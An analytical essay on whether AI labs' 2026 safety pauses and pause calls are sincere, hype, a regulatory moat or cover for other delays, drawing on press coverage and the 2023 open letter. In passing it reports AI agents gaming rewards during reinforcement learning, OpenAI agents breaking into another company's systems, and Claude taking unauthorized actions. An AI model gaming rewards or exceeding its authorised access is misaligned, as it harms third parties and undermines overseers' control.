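# Would an AI Lab's Safety Pause Be Dismissed as Hype or a Regulatory Moat?

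## What counts as a safety pause, and the cynical ways to read one

A safety pause occurs when an AI developer announces that it is halting or delaying some of its training and gives safety or security as the reason. In the second half of 2026, the two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each announced at least one.

The latest case began on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), he said that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It planned to use the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the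 model) and to work on alignment, meaning how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The essay also listed laws that Amodei wants for the whole industry.

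Taken at face value, the announcement means that people with an unusually close view of the technology thought it risky enough to justify losing time in a close race. A suspicious reader will see a newly listed company whose share price rose on the news and whose chief executive asked for regulation in the same text. Such suspicion is common; Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, observes that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Whether the company is sincere does not settle whether pausing is wise.

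### What a company can stop, and what it can keep running

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, goes through several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from very large amounts of data. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward for succeeding. It can also learn to get the reward by cheating, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have traced some of their 2026 incidents to this stage, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company's staff can then use the model, often before customers do, partly to build the next one. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The release stage brings in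 money from customers, and companies sometimes begin it with a few selected partners.

A company can sell one model while running reinforcement learning on a second and preparing to pretrain a third, so it can stop one of these activities and continue the others. Anthropic's November delay affected only pretraining, and Rojas notes that the current Claude models stayed available. For several weeks earlier in the year, the company had shut off the higher-risk environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises) used for reinforcement learning on unreleased models, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes. In the November essay, Anthropic also promised a trial "waiting period" of 14 days during which it will not use a new frontier model to improve future models. This restricts internal use but not training or sales.

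Public discussion uses the word "pause" for at least four kinds of act:

- A call to pause is a public request that the industry or governments slow down, made without stopping one's own work. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month stop is the best-known early case. A more recent one is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down.
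- A release hold keeps a finished model from general release while training and research continue, as when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April 2026.
- A partial training pause halts or delays one stage or one kind of training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.
- A full halt of capabilities work would end, for its duration, all training and research meant to make models more capable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done this. The nearest thing is a conditional promise by Amodei, who writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that AI cannot be built safely.

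Only a partial training pause and a full halt are safety pauses in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a company gives up much more with some of these acts than with others. A company can sign a statement and lose nothing. A release hold gives up some sales of one product, but the company still has the model and can use it. A partial training pause gives up time on one line of work, and a full halt, if it lasted, would eventually give up the company's place in the market. News coverage tends to blur these differences. Fortune's headline in November described Anthropic as pausing the "release" of its next model, but the article described a delay in training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more exact in August. It listed the limited releases and the paused work at the two labs, and added that "neither is stopping."

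### The hype, moat and cover readings

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings and its advocacy of regulation draw accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The accusations of hype and regulatory capture are about motive. A third accusation about motive, which Amodei does not list, applies to pauses in particular.

On the hype reading, a company warns or pauses to advertise how powerful its models are. A system that could do enormous harm must be powerful, and customers and investors want powerful systems. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI scientist and the founder of AMI Labs, made the general argument in May 2026 when he dismissed chief executives' forecasts of job losses, saying the executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell," as quoted in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*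 (2026). The blogger Rod Trent made the charge against Anthropic in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), writing that the company already has a marketing department called "existential risk."

If the hype reading is right, the company will probably emphasize dangers that also make the model look capable, such as skill at breaking into computers, and say less about plain defects. It will probably also keep selling its current products, end the pause before customers leave, and feature the delayed model's alarming history in the launch. A long pause followed by a quiet release would count against this reading.

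On the moat reading, the company wants rules that protect established companies from competitors. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still chairs the President's science advisory council, made this complaint in September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down on their own. He objected to the requests that came with the idea, which were a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability.

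A company with this motive would likely pair its pause with a request for legislation that closely matches what it already does. The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Anthropic fits this description. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei has only ever asked for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already has in place. Such a company would also likely lose interest in pausing once the law had passed or had clearly failed. The request for legislation is weak evidence by itself, because a company that honestly thought everyone should slow down would ask for rules too.

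On the cover reading, the pause hides a technical, financial or computing problem that would have caused the delay anyway. Hours after the November announcement, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models. If so, it might have planned all along to use the next weeks and its computing power for their later training. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, gives a financial version, connecting the September talk of slowing down with the billions that companies were spending on a race to build the biggest models.

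If a company is using safety as cover for a technical fault or a shortage of chips, it would probably resume work once the fault is fixed or the chips are available, whether or not it has made the safety improvements it named, and be reluctant to let outsiders look at the model or the training schedule.

These accusations are separate claims, though critics often make them together as if each supported the others, and some pairs fit badly. The hype reading works best if the company has a strikingly powerful model, while the most common form of the cover reading is that the new model has failed. A lab with a failed model has little to advertise. It could bluff and call the model too dangerous to continue, but the next release would expose the bluff. Hype and moat can also conflict, since strict rules on powerful models would burden the product the company was promoting, and a company interested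 only in publicity should prefer talking about rules to having them enacted. Moat and cover fit together more easily, because a stalled lab would want its rivals slowed. The same fact can therefore support one reading and weaken another. If Anthropic's next model turns out to be excellent, that will weaken the idea that the November delay concealed a failure, but not the idea that it filled a gap in the schedule.

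### Insincere, mistaken, or too small

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement drew several objections within days. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop on its own. The first two are charges of insincerity, the third is a charge of honest error, and the last is, at least on its surface, a complaint that the companies are doing too little.

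A criticism counts as cynical only if it accuses the lab of being insincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, made that accusation about Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

The charge of error is different, because a company can be wrong about a danger and still believe in it. Sacks has made both charges. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and were "becoming a panic." *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that in the same week he portrayed the alarm as a political manoeuvre and suggested that the resignation of a worried Anthropic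 researcher was "orchestrated." Both charges could be true, if some people staged an alarm that others then sincerely felt. But showing that the fear is overblown requires evidence of what the models can do, while showing that someone staged it requires evidence of what the companies knew and wanted. LeCun distinguished the two charges in 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder reported that he thought Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest" or "deluded" about current systems. A pause could respond to the accusation of dishonesty, but it has almost no bearing on whether Amodei is deluded.

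Unlike the cynics, the people who call the pauses too small mostly think the danger is real and larger than the companies admit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction, but his median estimate is that the six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two to three days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the lower speed to 85 km/h.

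A small pause can still raise doubts about sincerity, because six weeks is an odd response from a company that believes its work might end in catastrophe. A second commenter in the LessWrong thread offered an explanation with made-up but plausible figures. Suppose a lab thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it stays in front, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, the lab would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone, even though it sees a 20% chance of things going badly if it stays in front. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the lab's belief that it is safer than its rivals, which the lab has an interest in believing. So a lab could sincerely fear catastrophe and still pause only briefly, but a brief pause is weak evidence that it does.

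### Mixed motives

Real companies probably act from several motives. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but says that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share listing. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Some motives are also hard to classify. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that without a pause OpenAI would lose even more of its researchers. Keeping researchers is a business reason to pause, but it exists only because they are worried.

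Asking whether the company benefits does little to show whether a safety measure is sincere. Anthropic's declared strategy, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top," is to make responsible conduct advantageous so that competitors copy it. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. If the strategy works, sincere and insincere safety measures should both bring Anthropic some reward. The 7% rise in the share price is therefore very weak evidence either way, even leaving aside that weekend's rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption.

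A better question is whether the company would have paused anyway if it had seen no serious risk but its share listing, its rivals, the pending legislation and the state of its next model had all been the same. If it would still have stopped the same work for the same length of time, an outsider learns nothing about the risk from the pause, however anxious the chief executive may be. If it would have carried on, the pause is evidence that the company believed the risk was serious, even if it makes money from pausing. That belief is evidence of danger only so far as the company is a good judge. Safety can also explain part of a pause. If Anthropic's schedule had already contained a four-week gap, safety would account for two weeks of the six-week pause.

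This question is fairly easy to answer for OpenAI's August pause. The company's agents had broken into other companies' systems, the public knew about it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. Without the breach, OpenAI probably would not have paused then, although embarrassment may have played a part alongside fear. The question is harder to answer for Anthropic's November delay. Amodei says the company acted before anything had gone wrong. That is arguably what a careful developer should do, but it leaves outsiders with no event against which to check his explanation.

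## The claim that warnings of danger are advertising

Critics developed the hype reading years before any lab paused training, to explain why companies warn about their own products. It assumes that calling a product dangerous makes it seem powerful, and that seeming powerful helps it sell. It also assumes that a company loses very little by issuing a warning. On these assumptions, marketing looks like the best explanation for the warning.

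Some of the vocabulary for this claim comes from *You're Doing It Wrong*, in which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2021) coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's account of how powerful a technology is but calls it bad instead of good. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to Meta's investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating Meta's sales pitch. Vinsel had outside critics in mind. The charge against AI companies goes further because the companies issue the warnings themselves.

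Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Altman had himself warned in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

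Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about system cards, the reports on testing and failures that companies voluntarily publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story in which the model got a human worker to solve an anti-bot puzzle for it, but left out the prompts and human help involved. Well-known authors then retold the story to large audiences, which the article calls "the best advertising money can’t buy".

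The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, prefers the term "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Ford would never do this because the warning would lose sales, which is a problem for the argument that such warnings are hype. One reader commented on Newport's post that oil companies in the 1970s knew their product was harmful and hid it.

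Danger implies quality only when the harm would come from the product doing its job very well, as with a model that is good at breaking into computers. A warning that a model invents facts or ignores instructions is closer to a report of a defect, like the burning truck.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse.

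Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI had made matters worse by letting several journalists try the full model while most researchers could not.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. By then two young researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy, using about $50,000 of computing. With the final release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though its academic partners had found that misuse was possible. People in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's text just under 7 out of 10, and a team at the Middlebury Institute had tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda.

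The GPT-2 episode is weaker evidence of hype than its reputation suggests. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019 and eventually gave the model away, so it was hardly advertising to customers. It may have been advertising to investors, since it set up a for-profit arm in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But a lab that honestly overestimated the danger would have acted in much the same way. OpenAI also said at the time that it was withholding the model partly as an experiment in how to release such models, and that experiment could be reasonable even if the model turned out to be harmless. The episode does show that a lab's forecast of misuse can be wrong.

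### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and the comparison came up again on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set out the technical case the same day. Anthropic also published a system card, which was 244 pages long according to *The Deferral Trap*. The main concern was that the model could turn the software flaws it found into exploits (working methods of attack) and join those into a complete attack, as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained in May.

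Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model. The partners at launch included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It also set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

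Several people called this publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter The Batch, said the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in it, as in OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* was also sceptical. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", according to Platformer. Security people were more favourable. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The independent developer Simon Willison came to the same view on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary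 to me* (2026).

The sceptics have a point about presentation. Defenders needed some public notice that attacks might soon get easier, but Anthropic could have given that notice, and arranged access for the same partners, without a named initiative and a launch page. It could also have left the claims about capability to outside testers.

Outside testers mostly confirmed the capability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May,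 Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, addresses the accusation by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

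Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but partners were also spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities "aren’t just 'hype'". Anthropic's April announcement had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. The claim about exploiting them was well supported, but the claim about finding them was perhaps overstated.

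The public got a model of this class nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names on June 9. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters, went to vetted users. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

The timing of Anthropic's statements about its safeguards looks slightly odd. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it announced that its safeguards were robust enough. It may have finished testing in between, or the earlier post may have been out of date when it appeared, but the sequence would not have reassured a reader who suspected a sales campaign.

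Even so, Anthropic kept restricting access to the dangerous skill after it had the publicity, although it held the product back only briefly. In November the less restricted version of its newest model was still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Does danger talk sell?

A good test of the claim that danger attracts buyers would compare the sales of similar products with and without warnings. The evidence about AI companies is much less direct.

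Some evidence favours the critics. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of words in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 statements, posts and articles. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 at OpenAI. Anthropic was also doing at least reasonably well commercially. According to Platformer, its reported revenue in April was running at $30 billion a year and OpenAI's at $25 billion, although OpenAI disputed the accounting.

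The word count is a crude measure, though. Digital Today lists "vulnerability" among the counted terms, with 128 uses by Anthropic and 10 by OpenAI, and a company promoting a tool that finds vulnerabilities will use that word whether or not it is warning anyone. The revenue figures also reflect how good the products are. The Fable 5 launch post quotes more than a dozen early customers, who praise the model's coding, legal editing and financial analysis. None of them mentions danger, which suggests Anthropic thinks buyers want those skills. Security teams may be an exception, because the alarming skill is the one they are paying for.

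The argument that warnings are advertising to investors rests mostly on timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic filed for its share listing three days before its June post about a possible global slowdown, and that the figures it gave as signs of risk also showed its technical lead. Investors had already valued the company at $965 billion by then, and they may have been paying for the lead and ignoring the warnings.

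Public opinion is weak evidence against the claim that warnings work as advertising. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey that Axios cites, and Gallup put excitement among Gen Z at 22%. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) treats Amodei's constant talk of a safety problem as a marketing mistake. But people can dislike AI and still buy it, and most of the large contracts come from businesses. In a reply that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei denied that the warnings are the main cause of the public's mood and blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. If he is right, warnings do his company less harm than Gioino supposes, which supports the critics' premise that a company loses little by issuing them.

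The best evidence that warnings can be expensive comes from June. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The general public regained access on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Yann LeCun said Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". Fortune (2026) wrote that the order could cool investors' interest in the share listing. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that it drove European and Asian customers to look for other suppliers, though he also thought Anthropic's warnings had exaggerated the threat.

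It is not clear that the warnings caused the ban. The immediate trigger was that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack. David Sacks maintained that the government acted reluctantly, after Anthropic had played down the problem. OpenAI said far less about risk, and the government still required a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. The evidence is thin, but months of public alarm probably made officials quicker to act on the Amazon report.

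The ban also gave Anthropic a reason to change its emphasis. In April it had stressed how much more capable Mythos Preview was than other models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) stressed that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do what the government had been shown. The two claims are compatible, because the April claim concerned complete attacks and the June demonstration involved a few simple flaws. Still, Anthropic emphasized the comparison that helped it each time.

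Lawsuits could add to the cost, since a published warning is evidence that the company knew of a danger. But a clear warning can also protect a seller against the charge that it failed to warn its customers.

The cost of holding the model back is easier to estimate than the cost of the warnings. The $100 million in credits was valued at list price, and the same usage would have cost $40 million at the prices Anthropic set in June. Even $100 million was little more than a day's revenue at the April rate. Lost sales may have mattered more. If a general release in April would have raised revenue by a tenth (an invented figure), nine weeks of waiting cost about $500 million. The true loss could be close to zero if, as some suspected, Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely.

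### True warnings and good publicity

Mythos Preview was an excellent advertisement for Anthropic partly because it was a real advance in hacking ability. Glasswing's partners ran the model on their own code, and they would have found out within days if it had been ordinary. Customers who can test a claim of danger will stay impressed only if it is true.

So the publicity, like November's rise in the share price, does not reveal the company's motive. Suppose a company that believes its model is dangerous publishes a warning 90% of the time, and a company that only wants attention publishes one 60% of the time. If both kinds of company are equally likely at first, a warning raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to 60%. Learning that the warning also brought good publicity should not change that probability, because the warning would have brought good publicity in either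 case.

Outside tests are also limited evidence of motive. They can show that a warning is accurate, which removes one reason for suspicion, but a company with a strong product can advertise it truthfully.

Newport argues that people who truly believed their product might cause widespread harm would stop at once and try to stop everyone else, so companies that carry on must not believe it. This overlooks the possibility that a lab carries on because it expects a less careful rival to take its place. But if carrying on is evidence that a lab is insincere, a safety pause must also count as evidence that it is sincere, at least in proportion to how much of its work it stops.

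### What an advertiser would do with a pause

The Mythos hold suited an advertiser's aims, which are to get people to see a product and then buy it. Some of the world's largest technology buyers tried the model, journalists had a 244-page document to write about, and a cheaper version went on general sale nine weeks later. None of this proves that Anthropic planned the hold as a marketing campaign.

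A halt in training gives a company much less to advertise. While pretraining is delayed, there is no new model to demonstrate, no partner to praise it and no price to announce. The delay also pushes back the next product, which the advertising was supposed to sell. The company gets most of its headlines on the day of the announcement, but its losses grow every week that the training does not run. A company that wanted only publicity would therefore choose the shortest halt that still made news. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is short enough to fit that description, but a six-month halt would be very hard to explain as advertising.

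## Calling for a pause without pausing

A lab that wants publicity but finds even a short halt too expensive can call on every lab to halt instead. If nobody responds, it never has to do anything more. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and isn't bound by, so an insincere speaker can make them as easily as a sincere one.

Three calls of this kind drew wide attention: an open letter in March 2023, a post by Anthropic in June 2026 and a statement by AI company employees in July 2026. Each successive group had more power to stop the work itself but asked for less.

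### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

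The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI scientist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the early names. Most signers did not work at a company that could have trained anything stronger than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, counts more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. Signing took so little effort that people could add others' names, and the institute admitted that someone had done so "maliciously".

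The accusation of hype came first from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written about the dangers of large language models in 2021. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said in a statement that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the statement, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, with a summary asking regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

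Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the argument in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They called the letter criti-hype, Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats the seller's claims. To support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cited two papers, OpenAI's own on GPT-4 and one by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that exams designed for people reveal much about a model's usefulness. They added that fear of AI-generated propaganda gives companies a perfect excuse for keeping their models secret.

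This argument is mostly about the letter's effects. It isn't strictly cynical, because the signers could have been sincere and still have made OpenAI look formidable. Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right that the letter made GPT-4 look more capable than it was, but they were less right about what would follow. They expected the new risks to come mainly from the apps that companies were building around language models, and thought larger models mattered less than before. By 2026 the models themselves had become much more dangerous, as the British government's hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

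*The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog essay about the letter, makes a more commercial accusation. It argues that because the threshold was set exactly at the level of OpenAI's best model, a pause would have held back mainly OpenAI, while companies with weaker models, many of them employers of the signers, used the time to improve. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That was probably right, because the first rival models that clearly matched GPT-4 appeared about a year after its release, though six months would have narrowed the gap. Sam Altman also said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, OpenAI could even have announced that it was complying with the pause while barely changing its plans.

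Musk is the best example for people who suspect the signers wanted to catch up. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. Reporters found the registration in April, and he announced xAI publicly on July 12, well within the six-month pause he had asked of others. He did not break the letter's terms, because xAI's first model, Grok, came out in November and scored below GPT-4 on the company's own tests, which put it under the threshold. But as a signer who was setting up a competitor, he plainly had a commercial interest in the request.

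Musk had also been warning about AI for almost a decade, and he may have both feared the technology and wanted a share of it. Either way, his motives are poor evidence about everyone else's. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Bengio and Russell, and the other signers learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

A professor with no model to sell gains little from slowing OpenAI down. Some academics might have hoped for the research money that the letter requested, and others may have wanted to look responsible. Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, called the letter "virtue signalling". That charge fits the professors better than accusations of commercial motives do, but nobody can test it from their signatures, because signing required no sacrifice.

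No lab paused, and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) concedes that the letter "was not heeded". But most of the signers had no AI training of their own to stop, so the fact that training continued is not evidence that they were insincere.

### Anthropic's post of June 2026

Three years later, Anthropic, which had AI development of its own to pause, made the call. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm for AI's effects on society, published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had been OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 episode. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that he explained then why that model was too dangerous to release.

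The post was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark said this had not happened but might happen before most institutions were ready for it. They reported, for instance, that Mythos Preview could make a small model's training code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

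They then wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and that Anthropic would help develop ways to check that other developers had stopped. If such checks existed, they expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause, provided that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They did not offer to stop alone, because a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less". They wrote that it would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider public discussion they thought was missing.

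Much of the press treated this as a call for a pause. Fortune's headline was that Anthropic "urges a global pause", and Axios described the company as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. But The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider the company was not calling for a pause, only for leading developers to have systems in place that would allow one.

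Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligent AI also objected to the headlines. They pointed out that the post contained no call to pause and said its language was deliberately vague. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic wanted "it both ways", and called the suggestion an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" and "perfectly timed for the IPO". Marcus also gave up nothing when he signed the 2023 letter, but he had no frontier model in training at the time.

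Anthropic's position is at least coherent. Clark told CNN that the company would keep building, then compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause yet. But a company that never intends to pause could say the same thing.

The timing, three days after the filing for the share listing, drew the most suspicion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers wondered whether it was a way to stir up hype. *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) makes the opposite case from the company's history, noting that its founders worried about safety from the beginning and were uneasy even about the release of ChatGPT.

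The timing seems to me weak evidence that the post was an advertisement. The public could not buy Anthropic's shares until November, five months later, although large investors pay attention long before a listing. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to publish that week. President Trump had issued an executive order on government testing of frontier models two days earlier, and OpenAI's leaders published a similar essay within about a week. Favaro and Clark also weakened their own pitch in places. They called one of their most striking figures, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

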